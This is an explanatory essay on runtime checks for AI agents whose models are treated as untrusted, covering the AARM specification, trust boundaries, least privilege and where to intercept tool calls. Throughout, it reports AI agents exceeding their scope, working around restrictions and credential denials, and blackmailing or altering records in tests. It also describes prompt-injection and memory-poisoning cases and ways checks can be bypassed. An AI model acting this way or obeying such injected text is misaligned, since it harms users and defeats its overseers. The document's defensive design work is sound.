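# Runtime assurance for AI agents whose models are treated as untrusted

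## AI agents and the case for not trusting their models

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that pursues a task by calling tools. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can query a database, send an email, delete a file or change the settings of a cloud server, often with nobody reviewing the individual steps. Runtime assurance keeps such a system within safe limits during operation through checks on its actions that do not rely on the untrusted component. In an AI agent that component is the model, so the designer does not base any safety guarantee on the model behaving well. An untrusted model need not be hostile, much as a bank can require two signatures on a large payment without suspecting either clerk.

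### From a request to an action

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is an open specification of what a runtime security system for agents must do. It uses the example of a user who tells an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team.

The request goes first to the host, the software that runs the model, passes it information and carries out its tool calls. The host gives the model the user's words, the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, here a database and an email service. The model outputs only text, but part of that text can be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool, an operation and its parameters. The first call here is a database query for the sales figures. The host runs the query, adds the result to the model's earlier input and runs the model again. The model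 then produces a second tool call, to the email service, with the leadership team's addresses and the finished summary as parameters. The host sends the email and passes the confirmation back to the model. Finally, the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call, and the loop ends.

The host, not the model, accesses the database or mail server, using credentials the user has delegated, so other software can intervene between the model's request and its effect. Errico also distinguishes a tool call's output, which returns to the model and may shape its next step, from its effect, which is whatever changes in the outside world. The host can discard an output such as a query result, but some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone.

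Errico then gives a version of the task that goes wrong. The user asks for the same sales summary, but the agent queries the customer table, which holds personal data, and then requests an email to an outside partner with the subject "Customer Data". The agent has permission to use both tools. No one can tell from the tool call alone why the model produced it. The model may have misunderstood the task, an outsider may have planted an instruction in something it read, or its training may have given it goals that differ from the user's.

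### Mistakes, manipulation and goals

Agents can make mistakes without being attacked. A model's output is probabilistic, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs, and small misreadings add up over a long task. Errico calls one form of this intent drift. For example, a user asks for help preparing for a meeting about the Johnson account. The agent looks up the account, then searches emails from the client, one of which mentions a competitor's prices. It then searches for data on the competitor and, a few steps later, opens confidential strategy documents, with a plausible justification for each step. Errico also describes an agent that is denied permission and looks for different credentials when it should have reported the obstacle.

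Somewhat similar cases have happened in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

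Manipulation is mostly prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The text can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in a document, web page or tool result that the user may never see (indirect injection). Errico's examples include a PDF with hidden instructions to send personal data to an outside address, and a search tool that returns a fake maintenance notice with instructions to delete files. The attack is possible because the model receives everything through one channel. Microsoft engineers wrote in June 2026, when they introduced the company's Agent Control Specification, that an instruction in the prompt is in the same stream as retrieved content, tool results and potentially an attacker's text.

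How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and the test. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites attack success rates above 84% on Agent Security Bench, a 2024 benchmark. Because of the benchmark's age, that figure may not apply to current models.

The underlying fault is known as the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler had permission to write to its own system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write debugging text over the billing records.

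Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to express which authority it was using for which file. The code was correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions. Adding a check for sensitive file names would have been a poor repair, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever new ones appeared.

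An agent is a deputy of this kind with much less constrained instructions. In Errico's example, an agent with write access to a database reads an error message that recommends deleting a table to fix the problem, and the agent deletes it. The agent's credentials are valid and an ordinary permission check passes. Tymshare's compiler took its file names from a fixed place in a command, whereas an agent can pick up an instruction from anything it reads.

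A model's goals are the most disputed of the three grounds for distrust. Developers train a model on examples and rewards, and it may learn something different from what they intended. In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general release models, so this rate is not an estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use. But with internet access on, little besides the model's own understanding of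 the exercise kept it within scope, and in those 9 runs that understanding was not enough.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident, and three others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, partly to failures of operational security. It also faults the models for motivated reasoning and for a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The line between a mistake and a wrong goal is unclear in such cases, but someone designing a check on actions mostly doesn't need to settle it.

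### How far training helps

If training produced the problem, better training might remove it, and there is good evidence that it can remove much of it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined very similar opportunities lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

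The more striking result came from training on conversations very unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice without using tools. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data matched the best result of the direct approach, which had used about 85 million. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that training models on documents discussing the developer's statement of intended behaviour, before the usual alignment training, substantially reduced misconduct by agents.

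Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a related method on one model and found that it scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about aligned AI or misaligned AI. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) takes the view that alignment training often fails to generalise well, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have frequently changed its behaviour only in narrow settings. In the summer of 2026, a follow-up to Anthropic's original blackmail study described agents in simulated workplaces altering records and hiding a code change, even though the company had by then made substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

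These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods carry over to new situations much better than others, and warned that training directly on a test can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer elsewhere. They traced the original failures to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Bensalem and colleagues cite a similar result from a now-dated benchmark of sixteen agents, where scores were 68.4% for safe content and 30.4% for safe behaviour. A guarantee would require predicting how a trained model will act in situations no one has tested, and nobody has a way to do that.

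Reading a model's written reasoning fills less of this gap than it used to. Lindsey reports that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### Putting the check at the action

Errico concludes that a model that takes in hostile text and reasons opaquely cannot serve as a security boundary, because a control that relies on the model to behave well fails when an attacker manipulates the model or the model is wrong. The check therefore belongs at the tool call, where decisions become actions.

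Checking tool calls has practical advantages. A tool call has a defined structure that a program can inspect, unlike an intention. The call must pass through an interface before anything happens, so the program can stop it there, and the interface remains when a developer swaps one model for another. Errico divides an attack into injection, hijacking, execution and impact. The hijacking happens inside the model, where nobody can observe it, and by the time of the impact the email has been sent. AARM places its check just before execution. In the sales example, a rule against emailing outsiders after the agent has read personal data would stop the message to the partner, and the rule's author need not know whether the model was confused, deceived or pursuing something else.

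Treating models as untrusted does not imply that they are hostile, and Errico says outright that they are not. AARM also lists the host's own workflow code and tool results as untrusted. Good training still matters because the quality of the work within permitted actions depends on the model. A check can stop a sales report from reaching the wrong person, but it will not detect that the report has the wrong total or plays down a bad month. A model that rarely attempts forbidden actions also leaves fewer for an imperfect check to miss.

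A program that checks an agent's actions will be imperfect. Errico holds that actions carry enough meaning for a program to judge them, which is easy to accept for an email's recipient address but harder for its body. A model can paraphrase customer data so heavily that a simple comparison would miss it, and Errico concedes that this makes the data difficult to trace.

### Training, testing, prompts and runtime checks

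Training changes how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action. It also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which many organisations that deploy agents do not have. Bensalem and colleagues give this lack of access as one reason for studying external safeguards instead.

Testing before release samples the model's behaviour. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the possible failures of an agent are too open-ended for anyone to list at design time, so testing alone cannot establish safety. The point is an old one. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, discussed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems. If a team got in, it had found a flaw. If it failed, Anderson wrote, all anyone could say was that the security of the system was unknown. (No known team had failed.)

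Instructions in the prompt are the easiest safeguard to add and often the first one developers try. Microsoft's engineers call them useful but not enforceable. A sentence telling the model never to email outsiders is just more input text, and the rest of the input can outweigh it.

Runtime assurance acts later than any of these, checking each action with its actual parameters. Control engineers have long used the same principle, for instance in Simplex designs, where a simple trusted controller can take over from a complex one. However, a runtime check covers only the actions that reach it and the dangers that somebody wrote a rule about.

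Bensalem and colleagues go further and claim that no single layer of checks can suffice, because the facts it would need become available at different times. They imagine a care robot told to visit three rooms. A check on the plan can confirm that the visits are authorised, but only observing the ward will reveal that staff have closed one room for a clinical procedure. Their argument is strongest for machines that move, but the point about timing also applies to office software, since whether an email is safe to send may depend on what a query returned a moment earlier.

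### The reference monitor

Anderson's report also proposed the reference monitor, a design that later work on enforcement keeps returning to. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of them might be malicious, with a legitimate account and the ability to run arbitrary programs. The reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

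Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it defeats everything that depends on it. The system must always invoke it, and any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards. Finally, it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

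The report applied these demands to a Honeywell computer of the time. The computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran without that confinement when it acted on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor too large to analyze completely, because the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

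This translates fairly directly to agents. The agent takes the place of the user's program, the tools are the resources, and each tool call is an attempt to use one. A rule that exists only in the prompt is not tamper-proof, because an attacker's text can influence the same model that is supposed to obey the rule. A check that covers only some of an agent's tools is not always invoked. A second language model acting as the judge may be useful, but it is far too large to verify.

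Hardy's story shows where the original design falls short. Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's request, and the compiler had permission. A simple table of permissions would likewise allow both the customer query and the email to the partner. Errico proposes judging each action together with the session context, meaning the user's request, the earlier actions and the data read so far. This should catch more, but it makes Anderson's requirement for a small, fully testable mechanism harder to meet. For example, one of Errico's proposed signals is "semantic distance", an estimate of how far an action has strayed from the original request, computed by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. It is hard to see how anyone could test such an estimate completely. However, AARM also has a class of forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database, that a fixed rule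 blocks regardless of context. Anderson's standard still looks achievable for those.

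## Deciding what is trusted and how much authority the agent gets

Anderson's requirements apply to whatever enforces the rules, so a designer must first decide which parts of the system do the enforcing and which parts the enforcement must withstand. Security engineers call the line between these two groups the trust boundary. A part is "trusted" if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has found it reliable. A short list of trusted parts is therefore better than a long one.

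### AARM's list

Errico sorts the parts of an agent system into three groups. The trusted group includes the AARM system itself, which intercepts actions, keeps the session context, evaluates the rules and produces signed records. It also includes the cryptography and its keys, the policy store, the process by which people write policies, and the underlying operating system, network and hardware. Errico wants organisations to protect all of this as critical infrastructure, and warns that a compromise of the AARM system "undermines all guarantees".

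The untrusted group contains the model and its outputs, the host, the user's inputs, tool outputs and retrieved data, outside documents, emails and web pages, and the agent's memory and conversation history. Memory is easy to overlook. In one of Errico's examples, an attacker uses one session to plant a false preference for copying an outside address on emails about finance. The preference carries over to later sessions without further action by the attacker.

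AARM distrusts the user's inputs even though it also judges each action by how well it fits the user's original request. An attacker who can write that request can therefore make a harmful action look like the intended one. Fixed rules against forbidden actions provide some protection. If a rule forbids deleting the production database, the action stays forbidden even when a message claims that the chief executive urgently needs it done.

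Tool implementations and human approvers are partly trusted. AARM controls which tool the agent calls and with what parameters, but not what the tool then does, so a badly written tool may ignore a limit in its parameters. Approvers can be deceived or pressured, and they also get tired. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex.

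Errico leaves six things to other controls:

- poisoned training data or altered model weights
- attempts to overload the AARM system so that it stops working
- physical attacks and attacks on the infrastructure
- manipulation of the human approvers
- flaws inside the tools
- the security of the place where the agent's memory is stored

AARM only partly covers three further threats. A hijacked agent may pass its instructions on to other agents, which can't detect the problem. Sensitive data may leak through logs and error messages, outside any tool call. An attacker may also falsify the data an agent relies on without giving it any instructions. If someone alters a stock level in a database, for example, the agent may place an unnecessary order that breaks no rules.

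### Whether to trust the host

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) makes different assumptions about what to trust. It describes a host that developers can embed in a larger application to run agents on a user's own computer. It treats the language model as unreliable rather than malicious. The model may follow hostile instructions, misunderstand a policy, overgeneralise from what it has read or choose an unsafe action. Attackers in the paper's threat model act through channels such as web pages, plugins, tool descriptions and other agents. These assumptions don't conflict with AARM, and neither design accepts an instruction in a prompt as a security boundary.

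The two designs differ on whether to trust the host. Jin and colleagues trust the application that embeds Agentao, Agentao's own enforcement code, and the operating system's file permissions and process separation. They do not try to defend against a fully compromised machine, operating-system kernel or user account, and they offer no formal proof of safety. Errico distrusts the whole layer around the model, including its prompts, memory and workflow code.

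In Agentao, the model proposes a tool call, and the software running the model checks the call against the rules and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. This design is simple, and the check can use the user's request and the whole conversation.

A designer who distrusts the host can't put the only check there, because a faulty or altered host could skip it. The check has to run somewhere the host cannot change, and every tool call has to go through it. The checking system also has to keep the tools' credentials and use them only after it approves a call, because a host with the mail server's password could send mail without approval.

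Establishing what the user asked for also becomes harder. A checker placed between the host and the tools receives each call and its result, but Errico notes that it doesn't receive the original request unless another part of the system passes it on. If the host does so, the host is supplying the evidence used to check its own behavior, even though it is untrusted. The checker can keep its own list of past calls, but it needs to get the request from a trusted source, such as the screen where the user typed it.

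Whether this is worth the trouble depends on the host. Its workflow code is ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions it finds in a PDF. For a small host that a team can review, Agentao's assumption seems reasonable. It looks weaker if the host loads many plugins, and weaker still if the agent can run commands under the same user account as the host, since a manipulated model might then alter the program that is supposed to restrain it. Agentao has an optional sandbox for such commands, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. AARM isn't entirely consistent about distrusting the agent's software, since one of its approved designs puts the check inside that software.

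### Giving the agent less to misuse

Wherever the designer draws the boundary, the check will sometimes be wrong, and the damage then depends on what the agent's credentials allow. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions it needs for its current task. Errico's example of excessive permissions is a scheduling tool that needs calendar access but has full administrative access to a company's Google Workspace. Errico says this is common because developers ask for permissions they might need later, credentials are complicated to manage, and people underestimate how far the damage from a hijacked agent can spread.

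Suppose a user asks this agent to arrange a meeting, and a calendar entry it reads contains a planted instruction. If the calendar tool had the administrator's credentials, the hijacked agent could use it to reach email, stored files and administrative functions. With a calendar-only credential, Google's servers would refuse those requests, even if nobody had written a rule against the attack. The agent could still read private appointments, delete meetings, or send an outsider an invitation with confidential information in the description.

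AARM addresses this by issuing a credential for each action, limited to that operation. For the meeting, the checking system might issue one credential to look up when two colleagues are free on Tuesday and, once the agent has picked a time, another to create a single event. Neither would let the agent delete anything. The agent could still create an event with the wrong guest or text, so preventing that requires a rule about the action's parameters.

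No real check on an agent's calls is perfect, and a narrow credential can let the service that holds the data refuse some of the harmful calls that the check misses. Errico claims that even perfect judgement of context fails if the agent's identity is too powerful. This goes a little too far, since a perfect check would refuse the harmful calls whatever the credentials allowed.

Common practice is far from this. NIST describes developers giving agents long-lived keys because this is the fastest way to get a prototype working. Such a key often opens everything a service offers, works for anyone who obtains it, and may be stored unprotected in a configuration file or log. The post recommends short-lived credentials that cover a narrow task and work with only one service. It also points to an existing standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender of a token (a digital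 pass) to prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a stolen token is of little use alone. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, adds the principle of "least agency" in its list of risks for agentic applications. Under this principle, a system should have no more autonomy than its task requires. An agent with few permissions can still have more autonomy than it needs. For example, an agent that can read only the sales database may still decide which tables to query, how often and in what order. If the task is to produce a quarterly summary, a fixed script could run the query and email the result to a fixed list of people, while the model writes only the prose. An instruction hidden in the data could still spoil the prose, but the model would have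 no tool to call.

Agentao lets the user or the embedding application adjust autonomy more coarsely, through a read-only mode, a planning mode that forbids changes, a mode for edits within one project, and a full-access mode that still checks high-risk actions. Developers can also hide tools from the model, but Jin and colleagues rely on the permission check for enforcement.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compares agents with employees. In podcast remarks in The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella says AI agents need identities, permissions, and audits like employees*, he asked organisations to give agents identities, permissions, sandboxes and policies that someone can audit.

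Comparing an agent to an employee is useful because both can do harm with valid credentials and a legitimate reason to be there, which ordinary login checks miss. The comparison is less useful for deciding how much access to grant. Companies can give employees fairly broad access partly because employees work at human speed and have jobs to lose. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, according to Errico, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it. An agent that does part of an employee's work should probably have much less access than the employee.

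### Whose authority the agent is using

Errico wants every action tied to an identity with four layers: the person for whom the agent acts, the service account whose credentials it uses, the agent instance and session, and the role and permissions attached to each at that moment. In the sales example, the identity would include Alice as the requester, the agent's service account and the session number. The checking system has to verify these claims against a trusted source and confirm that they haven't been revoked. The action also has to stay linked to Alice if the agent delegates part of the work or waits for approval.

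If the agent logs in as Alice, an investigator can't tell which of them sent an email, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without revoking Alice's too. If fifty people share one service account, nobody can tell whose permissions should apply, which is close to the problem with Hardy's compiler.

NIST reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, and argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. NIST also criticizes running agents on a laptop under the user's own account, because the agent then impersonates the user and inherits broad access.

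An identity check establishes which agent is acting and for whom, but a hijacked agent can pass it as easily as an uncompromised one. In the version of Errico's sales task that goes wrong, the agent's name, account and session can all be correct when it tries to send customer data to the partner.

NIST began formal work on the subject with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a demonstration project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would produce a practical guide with example systems built from commercial products. It would cover identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate authority, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. It would deal with agents used inside organisations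 for office work, security and software development, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

The paper's candidates are existing standards, most of which already do these jobs for people and ordinary software. OAuth issues tokens that grant limited access, and OpenID Connect builds on it to establish who someone is. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, SCIM creates and removes accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control expresses permissions as a graph of users, objects and their attributes. The Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to find and call tools, is also a candidate and uses OAuth for authorisation.

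Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need to take. A payroll program needs much the same data every month, but an agent preparing for a client meeting may find out only halfway through whether it needs the client's emails. Issuing credentials for each action helps, because nobody has to predict the whole task in advance. But something must then decide at each step whether the agent needs the permission it has requested, and that is as hard as judging the action itself.

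The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November conference talk. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and two blog posts, one in August on bad habits and one in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed a draft project description as a future step. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) An organisation building an agent today can adopt the existing standards, but the project has not yet produced a finished guide or a test to pass.

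### Trusting the checker

One can object that all this only moves the designer's trust from the model to a checking program, the people who write its rules, and the operating system beneath it. If the checking system also issues credentials for each action, it needs the power to issue every credential that any of its agents might use, so an attacker who took it over would gain more authority than any one agent had.

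The usual reply is that these parts are smaller and easier to inspect than a model, which is plainly true of a single rule. Errico's rule against emailing outsiders after the agent has read personal data takes only a few lines, and people can inspect it in a way they can't inspect a large language model. It gives the same answer every time for the same facts, a colleague can test it, and instructions in a document can't create an exception to it.

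The reply is less convincing for a whole checking system. AARM requires interception, session context, policy evaluation, approvals, postponed decisions, signed records and the export of monitoring data, and the code for each may contain mistakes. The short email rule also works only if something has labelled the customer table as personal data. If a language model does the labelling, the rule depends on a component that nobody can fully inspect and that may process the same hostile text as the agent.

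*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends monitoring for unexpected activity and also validating and securing the monitors. These are two of its ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

The operating system cannot be defended as small. Anderson's panel already found the operating system of its day too large for that, and current ones are far larger. A better defence is that organisations depended on their operating systems long before they had agents, so an external check adds little new dependence. However, that dependence may be riskier with agents than with ordinary programs. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials in pursuit of its goal. AARM assumes that the operating system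 is sound, and Agentao excludes a compromised kernel. Neither therefore covers an agent that compromises the operating system, which is one of the cases a designer would most want to cover when the model is good at breaking into computers.

The people who write the rules can also leave one out, and a reviewer can read every rule without noticing the omission. AARM treats the whole process of writing policies as trusted. If a language model drafts the rules, an untrusted component has helped to write trusted rules, and the guarantee depends on how carefully somebody reads the draft.

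## Choosing where to intercept the agent's actions

A rule against emailing customer data works only if a program checks each email against it before the email is sent. The enforcement point is where an action is held until a policy engine, the program that evaluates the rules, returns a decision. Errico describes four places to put one: on the network between the agent and its tools, in the host's own code, in the operating system's kernel, and inside the service of a vendor that hosts the agent. An organisation's choice depends mostly on which of these it controls.

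### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a proxy server that uses the same protocol as the tools. The developer gives the agent the gateway's address in place of the tool servers' addresses and changes little else. Each tool call then goes to the gateway, which forwards it to the tool server if the rules allow it. Companies have long put similar proxies in front of databases and web services.

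The Model Context Protocol leaves room for such a component. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the protocol covers finding tools, calling them and handling their responses, but it doesn't decide whether a particular call may run. In an internal Microsoft test with 45 adversarial requests and 15 valid ones, the policy violation rate was 26.67% when safety instructions in the prompt were the only safeguard.

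The gateway gets good information about each call. Tools on such a protocol publish a description of themselves and the parameters they accept, so the gateway can reject a malformed call before it reaches the tool. The gateway can also record earlier calls. In the sales example, it would have a record of the customer query when the agent tried to email the partner, and could refuse the email on that basis.

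An interceptor that can't see the user's request has more trouble judging actions that the rules allow only if the user asked for them, such as deleting database records after the user wrote "clean up my test data". It could guess the user's intention from the pattern of calls, but Errico recommends giving it the request when the session starts.

Code on the agent's side cannot avoid the gateway if the network is configured to block every other route to the tools. The gateway still covers only tools that use the protocol, so direct web requests, raw database connections, local file access and shell commands bypass it. A gateway therefore suits an office agent whose tools are remote services much better than a coding agent, which does most of its work in files and a shell.

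### Code inside the host

An organisation that writes its own agent can put the check in the host by wrapping the functions that run the tools. Agent frameworks already provide hooks for this. LangChain, for instance, lets developers register code that runs at the start and end of each tool call. The wrapper can evaluate the rules itself or send the action to a separate service.

The wrapper has access to more information than any other interception point. It can read the user's original words, the whole conversation, the agent's memory and any reasoning the model writes down. Errico values the written reasoning in particular, because it may reveal that a task is drifting before the agent acts. But AARM also treats the model's output as untrusted, and a manipulated model can write a plausible justification, so the user's request is better evidence than the model's reasoning. The wrapper also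 works for every kind of tool that the developers have wrapped, including files and shell commands.

The wrapper may not check every tool call. It can miss a tool that someone adds later, or one that runs through a library outside the wrapped functions. A bug or a wrong setting can also let calls through unchecked, and malicious code in the host could call a tool directly. Errico rates this approach's resistance to bypass as medium and the gateway's as high. The agent's developers also have to keep the wrapper working as the framework changes.

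### Monitoring in the kernel

Programs open files, connect to networks and start other programs by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, administrators can use eBPF to load small programs into the kernel that run when chosen events occur. According to *AgentSight* (2025), the kernel first verifies that these programs will terminate and use memory safely. They can record system calls and, when used with Linux's interface for security modules, also refuse them.

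The agent's developers don't have to change anything, and the check works whether an action began as a tool call or inside a script. A process could escape it only by compromising the kernel or running outside the monitored machine, so Errico rates this as the hardest of the four methods to bypass. The machine's administrators do have to cooperate, and on Windows the method requires a Linux subsystem.

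System calls provide much less information, though. Whether an agent emails the sales report to the leadership team or customer data to the outside partner, the kernel handles a connection to the same mail server and some encrypted bytes. A rule that uses only system calls therefore has no sound basis for treating the two emails differently, even though the first is the agent's task and the second is a data breach.

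AARM does not allow vendors to claim compliance on the basis of kernel monitoring alone, because a compliant system has to judge some actions by their context. It must be able to block a normally permitted action that doesn't fit the user's request, permit a normally forbidden one that does, and postpone a decision when information is missing. A kernel monitor can enforce fixed prohibitions, such as never connecting to a known malicious address, but it has no access to the user's request or the meaning of the action. Errico recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop behind another design.

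*AgentSight* narrows the gap by intercepting both the agent's encrypted traffic and its system calls, but it is a tool for observing agents, not blocking them.

### Hooks from the vendor of a hosted agent

Many organisations use agents that run entirely on a vendor's computers, such as ChatGPT, Claude.ai or Microsoft Copilot. The customer can't reroute the agent's traffic, edit its code or administer its machines. Errico proposes that the vendor provide a hook in its software that queries the customer's policy service before each tool call and waits for the answer. Vendors could offer this through an interface much like the one that already lets customers install tools to extend what an agent can do.

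AARM sets conditions for such a hook. No tool may have any effect before the customer's service replies, and the vendor's software must be able to block, change or postpone the action based on the reply. The vendor must send the service at least the tool, operation, parameters, user and session. It must also offer a setting that refuses actions when the service does not reply in time.

With only this minimum, the customer can enforce fixed prohibitions and log calls, but cannot compare an action with the conversation that led to it. The vendor may have left some tools without a hook, which would let the agent bypass the checks, and the customer mostly has to trust the vendor that this hasn't happened. Errico also notes that vendors have little reason to build hooks until customers demand them, and that customers have had no standard to cite when they do.

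| Architecture | Information available | What it misses | Resistance to bypass by design | Who must cooperate | Can meet AARM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Protocol calls, their parameters and results | Actions outside the protocol; the user's request, unless the application passes it on | High, if the network blocks other routes | Network administrators | Yes |
| Code inside the host | User's request, conversation, memory and wrapped tools | Tools outside the wrapped code | Medium | The agent's developers | Yes |
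| Kernel monitoring | System calls from the agent's processes | Meaning of the action, the request, encrypted content | Very high | Machine administrators | No |
| Vendor hooks | Whatever the vendor passes on | Whatever the vendor withholds | Depends on the vendor | The vendor | Only if the hooks are sufficient |

### Meaning against coverage

A check close to the model can use the meaning of an action, but it works only if the host calls it and enforces its decision. A check in the kernel is hard to bypass, but most of the action's meaning is lost by the time it reaches the kernel.

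*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with a coding agent instructed to "run tests before committing". A check on tool calls can block a direct request to commit before the tests have run, but it misses a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. An operating-system sandbox covers the script, but it typically returns only a permission error, which doesn't identify the rule the agent broke.

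To find out how much a kernel could enforce, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. About 45% concerned something a kernel can check, either a single command, file access or connection (29%) or a sequence of events (16%). Another 38% depended on a file's contents, and 17% on how the model reasons or communicates. Even among the policies that left some trace in the system, only 26.4% named concrete commands and paths. A kernel can't enforce a policy such as "run the full test suite" until someone specifies which command runs it.

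ActPlane gets this missing detail from the agent, which has already read the project. The agent turns the instruction into a precise rule, and the kernel enforces it while tracking what has happened across files and processes. Errico's comparison lists the context available to a kernel monitor as "none", which slightly understates it, since a kernel can keep a history of its own events. On a benchmark built from these policies, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives.

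ActPlane lets an untrusted agent add its own rules, but limits the damage this could do by preventing the agent from weakening any rules already in force when it started. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for those earlier rules and describe the agent's own rules as help for a cooperative but fallible model.

*AgentKernel* (2026) combines the two levels differently. A check with access to the agent's identity, memory and the origin of its inputs first evaluates the tool call and works out which system calls the tool should need. The kernel then restricts the tool to those calls, starting before its first process runs. With gateways and wrappers, a tool can pass an inspection of its parameters and then do something else. The kernel restriction addresses this problem, but only for tools that run on the organisation's own machines, so it would not cover a remote email service.

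### Microsoft's eight interception points

AARM specifies what a hook must do but not its message format. Two specifications from 2026 go further towards a common interface, and both work mainly inside the host.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, still in public preview, defines eight points at which the host asks for a decision:

1. Agent startup: the configuration and environment, before the session begins.
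2. Input: the user's message, before it reaches the model.
3. Before a model call: everything the host is about to send to the model.
4. After a model call: the model's response, before the host acts on it.
5. Before a tool call: the tool's name and parameters.
6. After a tool call: the result, before it returns to the model.
7. Output: the final response, before it leaves the agent.
8. Agent shutdown: the state at the end of the session, for logging and audit.

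In the sales task, the four middle points recur each time the agent calls a tool. A policy could remove customers' names from the result after the database query, so that the model never receives them. Another could check the recipients before the agent sends the email.

At each interception point, the host sends a snapshot of the situation. The specification's software converts it to a standard form, adds evidence from any classifiers the organisation has configured, and runs the policy. The decision can be to allow the action, allow it with a warning, refuse it, refer it to an approver, or replace the content with an altered version. The host then has to carry out that decision.

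The software keeps no state between calls, so the host supplies a snapshot each time. In Microsoft's design, the snapshot contains earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of data read so far and the state of approvals. The same policy, snapshot and classifier evidence always produce the same decision, so an auditor can replay it. The host can also move between programming languages without rewriting the rules.

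The software also relies on the host to call it at every interception point, describe the session completely and truthfully, and obey its decision. Suppose a faulty host leaves the customer query out of the snapshot before the email to the partner. The software would then permit the email despite a policy against sending email after reading personal data, because the snapshot would not show that the agent had read any.

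The design therefore fits Agentao, which treats the host as trusted, better than AARM, which treats it as untrusted. The design protects against a manipulated model as long as the model can't alter the host.

### OWASP's hooks and separate guardian

The OWASP Agent Control Standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies work through them, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard* page. It began as an independent project, reached its first public version, 0.1.0, on 27 May 2026, and is now part of OWASP's project on generative AI security.

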